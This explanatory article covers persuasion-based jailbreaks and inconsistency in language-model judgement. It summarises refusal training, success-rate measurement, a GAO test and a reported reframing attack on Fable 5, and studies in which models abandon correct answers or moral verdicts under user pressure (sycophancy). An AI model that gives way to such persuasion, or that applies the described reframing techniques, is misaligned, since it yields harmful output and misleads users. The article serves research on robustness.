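# Incoherence in language model reasoning and its use in persuasion-based jailbreaks

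## What is a persuasion-based jailbreak?

A persuasion-based jailbreak is one or more messages in ordinary language that get a large language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The writer offers an argument, applies social pressure or reframes the request, for example as a plea, a professional's question or part of a story in which the forbidden answer seems appropriate. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their developers train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud, computer intrusion and other harms. Yet a model that has just refused a request will sometimes comply when the same person rewords it.

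One possible reason is that the judgement behind the refusal is unstable and changes with wording, under pressure, or between two cases that are alike in every relevant way. Whether this explanation is right depends partly on what a refusal is in a language model.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred such steps. In a chat, the text contains all the user's messages and the model's replies so far, along with the operator's instructions, which the user usually cannot see. Unless the product has a separate memory feature, nothing else carries over from one message to the next.

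Write *c* for the conversation and *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ for the tokens of the reply. Then

P(reply | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

Every factor depends on *c*, so a change anywhere in the conversation can affect all of them, even if the change has no bearing on whether the request is harmful.

Developers first train a model to predict an enormous body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost any kind of writing, including harmful kinds. They train it to refuse later, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. Raters compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a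 score *r* that predicts those marks. The standard formula puts the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Further training then makes high-scoring replies more probable. Direct preference optimisation is an alternative that trains the language model on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. To teach refusal with either of these last two methods, developers include harmful requests among the messages and treat a refusal as the better reply.

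This procedure shifts the probability that the model will refuse a request, rather than giving it a list of banned topics to look up. That probability may be close to one for a blunt request much like the ones in training, but a good deal lower for an unfamiliar or ambiguous request. The same training also rewards helpful answers to nearly everything else, so a request that looks partly harmful and partly legitimate triggers both the tendency to refuse and the tendency to help. Kumari's *Explained* describes a jailbreak as an attempt to exploit the gap between a model's tendency to follow instructions and its obligation to refuse harmful ones.

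Besides training a model to decline dangerous requests, many products run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and outputs and block the suspicious ones. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, distinguishes these two safeguards in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and uses "jailbreak" for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including classifiers. Questions about a model's judgement call for a narrower sense, in which a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. A request that only gets past a classifier may be one the model never tended to refuse. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

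### Counting successes

Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which it gets a response that a judge counts as compliance.

The judge can be a person, but a test may produce thousands of responses, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that receives the request, the response and grading instructions. Strict and lenient judges will grade some responses differently, such as those that open with a warning and then help, or those that agree to help but supply nothing useful. Grading errors also matter, especially when compliance is rare. Suppose a model complies with 10 of 100 requests, and the judge model correctly labels 90% of the compliant responses but also labels 5% of the refusals as compliant. On average, it will count 9 real successes and 4.5 false ones, so the published rate will be 13.5% instead of 10%.

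A jailbreak's reported success rate depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Two research groups could therefore test the same attack on the same model and report 10% and 65%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures success per attempt and the second measures success within ten attempts.

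Nor can a reader convert one into the other without knowing how the successes fall across requests. Each of these three imaginary models has the same average success rate on a single try:

| How the chance of success is spread | Success on one try | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every request | 10% | 65% |
| 0.2 on half the requests, none on the rest | 10% | 45% |
| Certain on a tenth of the requests, none on the rest | 10% | 10% |

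Repeated attempts greatly increase the attacker's chance of eventual success against the first model but don't help against the third. The arithmetic also assumes that each attempt starts in a new conversation. If the attacker continues the old one, the model generates its next reply from text that includes the earlier refusal, which may raise or lower the odds of success.

The number of tries also affects how dangerous a jailbreak is in practice. On Anthropic's proposed severity scale, a technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores lower for ease of use than one that works on the first or second try.

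In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tried to get information for planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that their prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, and that the investigators then got round those safeguards with common techniques. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they ran the experiment once on each platform and that each run took less than twelve hours. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO withheld the prompts and agreed that so few trials could not support statistical conclusions or a ranking of the platforms. The test gives no attack success rate, and it does not separate the effect of persuasion from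 that of the other techniques.

### Persuasion among other attacks

Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. Persuasion is one family, and encoding and obfuscation together make up another. An attacker who uses encoding or obfuscation changes how the request is written, for instance with misspellings, swapped characters or split words, to make it less like the text that safety training covered. The model can still understand the request, but its tendency to refuse does not extend to the request in that form. Giarrusso and colleagues call this failure mismatched generalisation, a term they take from Wei and colleagues.

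Persuasion also differs from the use of optimised strings, which are sequences of characters that make a model more likely to comply when an attacker adds them to a request. A program searches for these strings, which often look like gibberish to people. Many of the search methods need access to the model's internals.

Anyone who reads the transcript of a persuasion-based jailbreak can see what the user asked for and what reason the user gave, and can judge whether the reason was good. A string of gibberish contains no reason that a reader could assess. This makes persuasion the most informative kind of jailbreak for studying inconsistent judgement, because a reader can check whether anything that came after the model's first answer justified its second.

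The category's boundaries are not sharp. "Ordinary language" covers more than the persuasion family of Giarrusso and colleagues. They classify fictional scenarios as impersonation and false claims of administrator status as privilege escalation, though both use plain words to change how the request appears. They also classify rewording that preserves a request's intent as obfuscation, but when the new wording is plain, it changes the framing and belongs with persuasion. Attackers also combine techniques, and Giarrusso and colleagues designed their labels to record the combinations.

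Research on persuasion-based jailbreaks usually assumes an outside attacker who can only send messages and read replies. Such assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do are called a threat model. The attacker cannot inspect or change the model's parameters, its training data or the operator's instructions, which security researchers call a black-box setting. The attacker can rephrase, argue, start a new conversation and try again, unless the provider suspends the account.

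Giarrusso and colleagues worked in this setting, giving 48 participants from a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, averaging 2.95 adversarial prompts each. The study illustrates how little equipment such an attack needs, but it is a poor guide to how the largest commercial models would hold up, because Minerva-7B is far smaller and was given tasks as mild as revealing a hidden word.

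Many attacks are multi-turn conversations in which a series of innocent-looking messages leads gradually to the harmful request. Some attacks target reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out intermediate reasoning before answering.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic, a reworded request contributed to the temporary removal of two of the world's most capable AI models in June 2026. The company had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A Reuters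 report, published by Deccan Chronicle as *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026), covered the news the next day.

Bloomberg saw the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which confirms that the order existed, but the motive is less certain. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries Bloomberg's account, notes that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions and that the administration had not commented on its reasons. The link to a jailbreak comes from Anthropic, whose *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. By the end of the month, the company had added that researchers at Amazon found the method. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to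 write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one.

The method seems to have been simple. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the researchers reframed a security exercise as a code repair job. They used no odd characters and had no access to the model's internals. Techzine doubts that this counts as a jailbreak and calls it minor at most, but admits that it knows few of the specifics. Anthropic also played down the finding, and reported that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can try to check the claim.

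The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also highlights this figure. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

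The episode is incomplete evidence about persuasion because Anthropic's account leaves unclear whether the new wording overcame a refusal that the model had learned or got past a classifier that should have stopped the request. It does show that the choice of words can matter. Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, connected the withdrawal with experiments in which researchers used tactics from human social psychology, such as appeals to authority, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models from all three companies were susceptible. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said that people "may not need to be computer security experts" to get models to misbehave.

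### A refusal that gives way

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer has trained a model never to reveal how stage magic works. A user asks how a magician makes a coin vanish. The model declines, saying that audiences enjoy magic because they don't know the secret. The user replies that the trick is for a niece's birthday, that any public library has books on the subject, and that the model explained earlier how film crews fake a snowstorm, which also fools an audience. The model says these are fair points and describes how to hide the coin in the palm.

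The trick and the rule against explaining it are the same in both answers. The niece is new, but the model can't check that she exists, and it isn't obvious why she should matter. The library books were already on the shelf when the model first refused. The comparison with the snowstorm is a real argument and may be sound, in which case the first answer was a mistake and the second corrected it. Or perhaps the content of the message made no difference, and any insistence would have worked. The change could also have been due to chance. If the model had a one-in-ten chance of explaining the trick each time, a second request would sometimes succeed without an argument.

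A single transcript isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart. An experimenter would have to ask the original question in many fresh conversations to measure how often lucky answers occur. They would also have to try replacing the snowstorm argument with a worthless one of the same length and tone, and try having the user simply ask again. If the worthless argument worked as well as the good one, it would be hard to claim that the model had been convinced.

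## In what ways can a language model's judgements be inconsistent?

The model in the coin example changed its answer partway through a conversation. Models can also give different verdicts on the same story in separate conversations, treat two similar cases differently, or call a request harmful and then fulfil it. Each failure needs its own definition because detecting it requires a different comparison, and a model may show one without the others.

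### Four kinds of inconsistency

Write J(x) for the verdict a model gives on a text x, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". Let w be a change that affects only irrelevant features of the text. A consistent model gives the same verdict before and after the change, so J(x) = J(w(x)). Framing inconsistency is a failure of this invariance:

J(x) ≠ J(w(x)).

A language model's judgement can depend on a detail that shouldn't affect it. Suppose a user asks whether it was wrong to return a borrowed book with a coffee stain on the cover and say nothing about it, and the model answers that it was. In a new conversation, the user tells the same story, except that the book goes back on a Thursday instead of a Tuesday, and the model answers that it wasn't wrong.

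*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose which group of people survives by answering "Case 1" or "Case 2". Relabelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' preferences and often reversed them, even though the labels are morally irrelevant. The models are now old. On questions that involved no real dilemma, their accuracy stayed high across the different prompts, so labels seem to change the verdict mainly when the considerations on each side are close to balanced.

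A flip happens within a single conversation. If *c* is the conversation so far and *m* is the user's next message, the model flips when J(*c*) ≠ J(*c* + *m*) even though *m* contains no new evidence or sound argument. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers Canberra, the user writes "I don't think so", and the model switches to Sydney. Flips on factual questions are common, and researchers have studied them specifically.

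Cross-case inconsistency occurs when a model judges two cases, x and y, differently although they do not differ in any relevant respect, so that J(x) ≠ J(y). For example, a model might say that a teacher should give a student an extra day for an essay because she lost an evening to a cancelled train, but say no when another student asks the same because of a cancelled bus. Framing inconsistency, by contrast, involves two descriptions of the same case.

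It is hard to find pairs of cases that everyone accepts as equivalent. The philosophy group MINT Research avoids this problem by using a series of options that increase in value, such as greater and greater amounts of human happiness. The model chooses between each option and a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. As the options get better, the chance that the model picks them over the alternative should never fall. On average, models' rankings passed this test only 59.5% of the time, and turning on step-by-step reasoning generally raised the score. In the published example, the researchers ran only twenty trials per option, so chance alone will produce some of the small drops, but it is less likely to explain a large one.

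The last kind of inconsistency is the judgement–action gap. Let A(x) be what the model does with a request x. There is a gap when J(x) is "harmful" and A(x) is "comply". In the coin example, a model would show this gap if it wrote that an explanation would ruin the trick for the audience and then gave the explanation. An experimenter can measure the gap by asking the model to classify a set of requests and then making those requests in fresh conversations. If the model calls 80 of 100 requests harmful and fulfils 20 of those 80, the gap is 25%. If it also fulfils harmful requests among the other 20, those are errors of judgement and don't count towards the gap. A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, may also show that it recognises harm, and that evidence bears on why moral dilemmas weaken refusals.

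### Random variation and justified revision

A model can give different verdicts on the same text because software draws each token at random. If a model answers "wrong" to the story of the stained book with probability 0.9, two fresh conversations with identical wording will produce different verdicts 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. An experimenter who tries each of two wordings once per story and finds 18% disagreement therefore has no evidence of a framing effect. If the second wording lowers the probability to 0.6, the expected disagreement rises to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%, and the excess over 18% is due to the wording.

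Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, measure a model's uncertainty about a choice separately from the consistency of that choice. A companion article, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), explains how to interpret the two measures together. A model is certain but inconsistent if it gives the same answer every time to one wording of a question and reliably gives a different answer to another wording. Such a model may be responding mostly to some part of the question unrelated to its meaning.

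When the verdict varies, J(x) could stand for the verdict the model gives most often. This is simple but misses changes that matter for refusals. For example, a model might refuse a request 99% of the time in one wording and 90% of the time in another. The most common verdict is "refuse" for both, but an attempt is ten times as likely to succeed with the second wording. For jailbreaks, it is better to compare the probabilities of refusal.

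Many experimenters set a model's temperature to zero, so that it takes the most probable token at each step. This removes most of the random variation, though commercial systems still aren't perfectly repeatable. It also hides how close the model was to giving a different answer.

A model should sometimes change its verdict when given a new fact. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for coffee. Ordinarily one should keep the promise, but someone who learns on the way that their child has had a medical emergency should break it. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that a new fact can make a previously acceptable conclusion unacceptable. A model that couldn't revise its verdict in this case would be worse at moral reasoning, even if it looked more consistent.

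The difficulty is that a user's message may contain a new claim that the model has no means of checking, like the niece's birthday in the coin example. Whether a claim counts as evidence depends on who would make it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmless, after the user has offered an explanation, are

prior odds × P(explanation | harmless) / P(explanation | harmful).

The odds that a user is honest rise fivefold if honest users are five times as likely as dishonest ones to offer the explanation, but they don't change if everyone who wants the answer would say the same thing. A user can easily invent a niece, so when a model reverses a refusal because of a claim like that, the change is much closer to a flip than to a justified revision, even though the conversation contains something new.

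### Scoring a whole conversation

Counting how often a model changes its answer doesn't show when the changes happen. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure that would penalise a model more for giving up a correct answer early than late. They asked models multiple-choice questions and kept those the model first answered correctly, so that any lasting change would be for the worse. They then followed up with challenges such as "Are you sure?" Average accuracy over the follow-ups is the same for a model that answers wrongly in the first round and recovers in the second as for one that stays correct in the first and answers wrongly in the second.

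Their alternative, Position-Weighted Consistency, gives each turn less weight than the one before. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the answer at turn *i* is correct and 0 if it isn't, with turn 0 as the initial answer. The score for *n* turns is

*s*₀ + *s*₁γ + *s*₂γ² + … + *s*ₙ₋₁γⁿ⁻¹,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1/2. Take γ = 0.4. A model whose answers run 1, 0, 1, 1 (right, wrong, right, right) scores 1 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 1.224. A model whose answers run 1, 1, 0, 0 scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The second model gave fewer correct answers but has the higher score, because it held out longer before its first failure.

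The limit of 1/2 guarantees that this will always happen. Suppose two models match until turn *i*, where one answers correctly and the other fails. The failure costs γⁱ. Even if the model that failed is right at every later turn and its rival is never right again, it can win back no more than

γⁱ⁺¹ + γⁱ⁺² + γⁱ⁺³ + … = γⁱ × γ / (1 − γ).

When γ is below 1/2, the fraction γ / (1 − γ) is below 1, so all the later successes together add less to the score than the one failure takes away. At γ = 0.4, they can recover at most two-thirds of the loss. At γ = 0.7, later successes can outweigh an earlier failure. For example, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 scores 1.833, while 1, 1, 0, 0 scores 1.7.

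The measure captures differences that average accuracy misses. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash were correct in almost the same share of follow-up rounds, 41.6% and 41.8%, but Llama scored 1.45 and Gemini 1.25 because Gemini tended to give way sooner. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same γ, because the maximum score is 1 / (1 − γ), or 1.67 for γ = 0.4. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports scores of up to 1.80, which requires a γ above 0.44.

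One could apply the same formula to refusals by setting *s*ᵢ to 1 whenever the model refuses, but the score would be a poor guide to safety. A model that refuses three times and complies on the fourth request scores higher than one that complies on the second and then recovers, even though the attacker gets the answer in both conversations. Attack success rate is more relevant because it counts both conversations as successes. Position-Weighted Consistency is more useful for studying how a model gives way, and only when the experimenter knows which answer is right. A model that never changed its answers, even when they were wrong, would score very well on questions it had first answered correctly.

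### How stable are moral judgements?

Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, but an experimenter can still change how a dilemma is presented and see whether the model's verdict changes. Tennant and colleagues did this with four frontier models: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face, each with one consideration for an action and one against. A simulated user presented the two considerations in either order, in one message or over two, with or without stating an opinion, and with or without adding further considerations. This produced 48,000 conversations across the four models. A judge model rated each reply from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"), and its ratings exactly matched those of human raters in 86% of a sample.

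Changing the order of the two considerations reversed the recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Switching between one message and two changed it in 10–24%. These are framing inconsistencies, because they appear across separate conversations about the same dilemma. The later consideration had more influence when the two came in separate messages, but order made no significant difference to the average judgement when they came in one message. This could matter for persuasion, since a user who argues with a refusal always sends the last message before the model's next reply.

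The effect of the user's opinion was smaller on average. In these conversations the model's first reply was a fixed text asking what the user thought, and the user then supported or opposed the action. GPT and both Gemini models shifted their final judgements towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on a scale two points wide, so the largest average shift was 6.5% of the scale's length. In single cases the shift reached 1.5 points, enough to turn a firm yes into a no. Claude showed no significant shift. A tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement is called sycophancy. Tennant and colleagues also found it in the justifications, where models were more likely to use language that vindicated the user's view after the user had stated it.

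An irrelevant request to talk about the weather did not change the same models' judgements, and a relevant new fact usually moved them in the right direction. In one scenario, a model advised a hotel guest to expose unethical practices at a resort and was then told that the guest had no internet access and was leaving in two hours.

The figures for order and length are hard to interpret exactly for two reasons. The researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a small push could move a verdict across the midpoint. They also ran each conversation with a single random seed at temperature zero, so they did not directly measure how often a verdict would change if the same conversation were repeated.

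*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how consistently models give the same moral verdict when a prompt is repeated. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. They had four models from 2024 and 2025 choose among five verdicts: the narrator, the other party, everyone, no one, or not enough information. They also had another model rewrite the posts in various ways, and separately changed the "protocol", the instructions and format for giving a verdict, without changing the story.

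| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (at least one of three repeats differed) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A cue such as "my friends say I was right" | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the narration | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system message instead of the user's | 22.5% |
| No instructions or verdict labels at all | 55.0% |

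Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits change verdicts no more than random variation does. Their comparison slightly favours the models, because the first row counts a story as unstable if any of three runs differs from the others, while the second compares one new verdict with the most common of the three. If a model strays from its usual verdict once in 30 runs, three runs will disagree about 10% of the time, but a new verdict will differ from the usual one only about 3% of the time. Trivial edits may therefore have a small effect that the comparison hides. The effects of point of view and protocol are too large for this difference in counting to matter.

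In a larger comparison that included the rewritten stories, structured protocols, those that ask for one of the fixed verdicts, agreed in 67.6% of cases, with κ = 0.55. The second number, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

We find *p*ₑ by multiplying the shares of cases in which each protocol gives a particular verdict, then adding the products for all verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The published figures imply a *p*ₑ of about 0.28, so the protocols achieved (0.676 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or 55%, of the agreement available beyond chance. Kappa can mislead when nearly all answers are the same. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten stories to see whether the rewriting had changed the intended feature.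 One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98. They agreed on 98%, but chance agreement was also 98%, so kappa was 0.

Only 35.7% of verdicts matched when the comparison also included the protocol without labels. This figure is less reliable than the 67.6% because it depends on a classifier to convert the model's free-form advice into one of the five verdicts, and the classifier agreed with human readers only about half the time.

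Point of view may be relevant to blame, since Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing a story from first to third person can alter how much responsibility or intention it conveys. The persuasion cues may be relevant too. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When the rewrite replaced his question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The events were the same, but a reader could reasonably see the man's certainty as part of his conduct. The protocol results are better evidence of inconsistency, because the placement of instructions has no bearing on who was at fault.

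*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), however, found several large models relatively consistent across paraphrases of eight thousand questions on more than 300 topics. This fits the small effect that trivial edits had on the Reddit stories, where the instability was concentrated in particular verdicts. Across all the rewritings of those stories, "no one at fault" changed in 54% of comparisons, compared with 8.9% for "the other party at fault". If refusals behave similarly, rewording should rarely change whether a model refuses a plainly dangerous request, but should do so much more often for a borderline one.

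### Is inconsistency always a fault?

Much of this research assumes that a model ought to be consistent. *SaGE* (2024), a framework for measuring moral consistency, defines such consistency as the ability to preserve non-contradictory moral values across different types of situations, and notes that many consider it the hallmark of ethics. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, go further and argue that coherence has to come before alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, because developers have nothing stable to align if a system can't reproduce its commitments from one prompt to the next.

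Their evidence comes from three fairly small open models. For each scenario, they wrote three closely related questions within one school of ethics: deontology (which judges acts by rules), utilitarianism (by results) or virtue ethics (by the character of the person acting). They translated the answers into logical statements and checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%. Each scenario yields only three pairs per model, so the individual rates are rough. The questions also differed slightly in moral tension, and some of the contradictions may be reasonable responses to that. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, found that models invoke several ethical frameworks while reasoning. Mixing frameworks isn't in itself a contradiction, since people also do it when they weigh a rule against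 its consequences.

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues reject the assumption that models should always be consistent. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each, inconsistency is sometimes both justified and desirable. They still consider consistency good, but think a model may depart from it if it has a recognisable moral or contextual reason and makes that reason transparent. They criticise recent benchmarks for treating consistency as an unqualified good.

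In the coin trick example, the model refused to explain the trick but explained how film crews fake a snowstorm, and the user objected that both deceive an audience. A benchmark that paired the two requests as "secrets behind an illusion" would lower the model's score for answering one and refusing the other. But the model had refused because people enjoy magic when they don't know how it works. That reason doesn't extend to the snowstorm, because filmgoers know the snow may be fake and often enjoy learning how the crew made it. The different treatment was justified and the model had stated its reason, so it met both of the conditions that Stenseke and colleagues set. The user's argument was unsound, and the model flipped when it should have kept refusing.

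This pair is better evidence for the criticism of benchmarks than for the claim that inconsistency can be justified. The cases differed in a relevant respect, so treating them differently was not cross-case inconsistency as defined earlier. A stronger example would need two cases that are alike in every relevant respect but still justify different treatment. If two equally deserving fans want the last ticket to a concert, for instance, it is fair to draw lots and give it to one of them. That justification depends on scarcity, however. A model that receives two equivalent requests for the secret of a trick can answer both or refuse both, so scarcity does not justify treating them differently.

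Requiring a transparent reason also has a weakness, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any distinction. The study by Tennant and colleagues suggests that models sometimes tailor their reasons to the user's opinion. But an experimenter can at least check whether a model applies its stated reason consistently. If it refuses to explain the coin trick because the audience's pleasure depends on not knowing, it should also refuse to explain a card trick, and keep refusing when the user insists.

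## How easily do models give up correct answers under pressure?

Factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, have settled answers, so researchers can use them to measure the effect of persuasion without first deciding what a model ought to refuse, which people can disagree about. If a model answers correctly and then switches to a wrong answer without receiving new evidence, it has made a mistake.

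Much of this research builds on *The Earth is Flat because...* (2024), in which Xu and colleagues tried to persuade models to abandon facts over several messages. They repeated a false claim, argued for it, cited credible-sounding sources or appealed to emotion. Some models eventually asserted that the Earth is flat.

### Eight challenges to a correct answer

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li and colleagues gave nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions on 39 subjects, each with four options. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight follow-up messages in random order, none of which contained any evidence. They asked whether the model was sure, told it to think again, proposed a particular wrong answer, feigned hurt feelings, insulted the reply, claimed expertise, claimed that most people disagreed, and pretended to agree with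 the model while naming a wrong answer.

The baseline was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model not trained in step-by-step reasoning, which had done best in the group's earlier paper, *Firm or Fickle?* Eight of the nine reasoning models had significantly higher Position-Weighted Consistency than GPT-4o. Cohen's *d* measures the size of each improvement by dividing the difference between two average scores by their standard deviation, which is how widely scores vary from question to question. It ranged from 0.12 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.40 for Grok-4.1. By the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so these gains are modest. This is partly because GPT-4o was already right in 91.3% of follow-up rounds, which left little room for improvement.

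The reasoning models differed from one another much more than these figures suggest:

| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Flipped at least once | Correct in follow-up rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 (5%) | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 (6%) | 98.9% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 39 (7%) | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 (13%) | 96.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 92 (14%) | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 (16%) | 96.5% |
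| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 (20%) | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 (40%) | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 (52%) | 86.3% |

GPT-OSS kept its answer through all eight challenges on 591 questions and changed it on 30. Claude 4.5 (which Claude 4.5 model is not specified) kept its answer on 317 and changed it on 347. Claude 4.5 answered the most questions correctly at the start, but it was the only model that was not more consistent than GPT-4o, and its accuracy in the follow-up rounds was significantly lower than GPT-4o's.

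Most of Claude's flips were temporary. Judging by the round-by-round figures, it was right again on 253 of those 347 questions after the last challenge. A student who read to the end of such a conversation would usually leave with the right answer, but someone trying to extract forbidden information would need only one lapse.

The last column of the table covers only questions that the model first got right, because nobody challenged the wrong answers. GPT-5.1 was correct on 82.6% of all the questions at the start and on 98.9% of the follow-ups. The comparison therefore can't show that models with this pattern used the extra rounds to recover from errors, as Li and colleagues suggest they may have.

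The study also doesn't show whether reasoning explains why most of these newer models resisted pressure better than GPT-4o, the baseline. GPT-4o is older than the other models and differs from them in many ways besides reasoning. It also answered only 78% of the questions correctly at first, so the questions on which it had a correct answer to defend were probably easier on the whole.

### Five ways of giving way

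Li and colleagues sorted the failures into five modes. Four correspond to the kind of message the model gave in to, and the fifth describes a pattern over the whole conversation.

| Failure mode | How to recognise it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | Gives way to "Are you sure?" or a demand to think again | 338 |
| Social conformity | Gives way to claimed expertise, majority opinion or false agreement | 337 |
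| Emotional susceptibility | Gives way to hurt feelings or an insult | 278 |
| Suggestion hijacking | Adopts a wrong answer that the user proposed | 155 |
| Reasoning fatigue | Wavers or gives way late in a long exchange | 239 |

In an example of social conformity, Claude correctly identified Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus after being told that most people disagreed. In an example of suggestion hijacking, Grok-4.1 correctly said that the skin is the largest organ in the human body, then agreed when the user proposed the liver. It explained that the liver is the largest *internal* organ, although the question was not limited to internal organs.

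Self-doubt and social conformity make up half of the 1,347 cases, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that most flips come from internal uncertainty or deference to social signals. The numbers don't support this very well. For every model, the first four modes add up exactly to the number of questions on which it flipped, 1,108 in all, so the fatigue cases must be some of the same questions counted again. Without them, self-doubt and conformity account for 61% of the flips. But five of the eight messages fall under those two modes, so they would account for about 62.5% of the flips if all eight messages worked equally well.

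The fatigue category has a similar problem. Each model has as many fatigue cases as questions on which its answer changed between right and wrong at least three times. These changes show that the answer was unstable, but not that the model's reasoning deteriorated as the conversation went on.

Li and colleagues also compared how often models flipped in response to each message. Proposing a specific wrong answer worked best overall, with the highest or second-highest flip rate on every model. Claiming to be an expert worked least well on most models. Other weaknesses varied by model. Claude was especially likely to flip when told that most people disagreed, while the GPT models were mostly unaffected by this but more sensitive to expressions of hurt feelings and insults.

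The advantage of a specific suggestion is less clear when each question counts once. Grok-4.1 was unusually vulnerable to suggestion hijacking, which accounts for 44 of its 92 flips. For the other eight models, it accounts for 111 of 1,016 flips, or 11%, slightly less than the one-eighth expected if all eight messages were equally effective.

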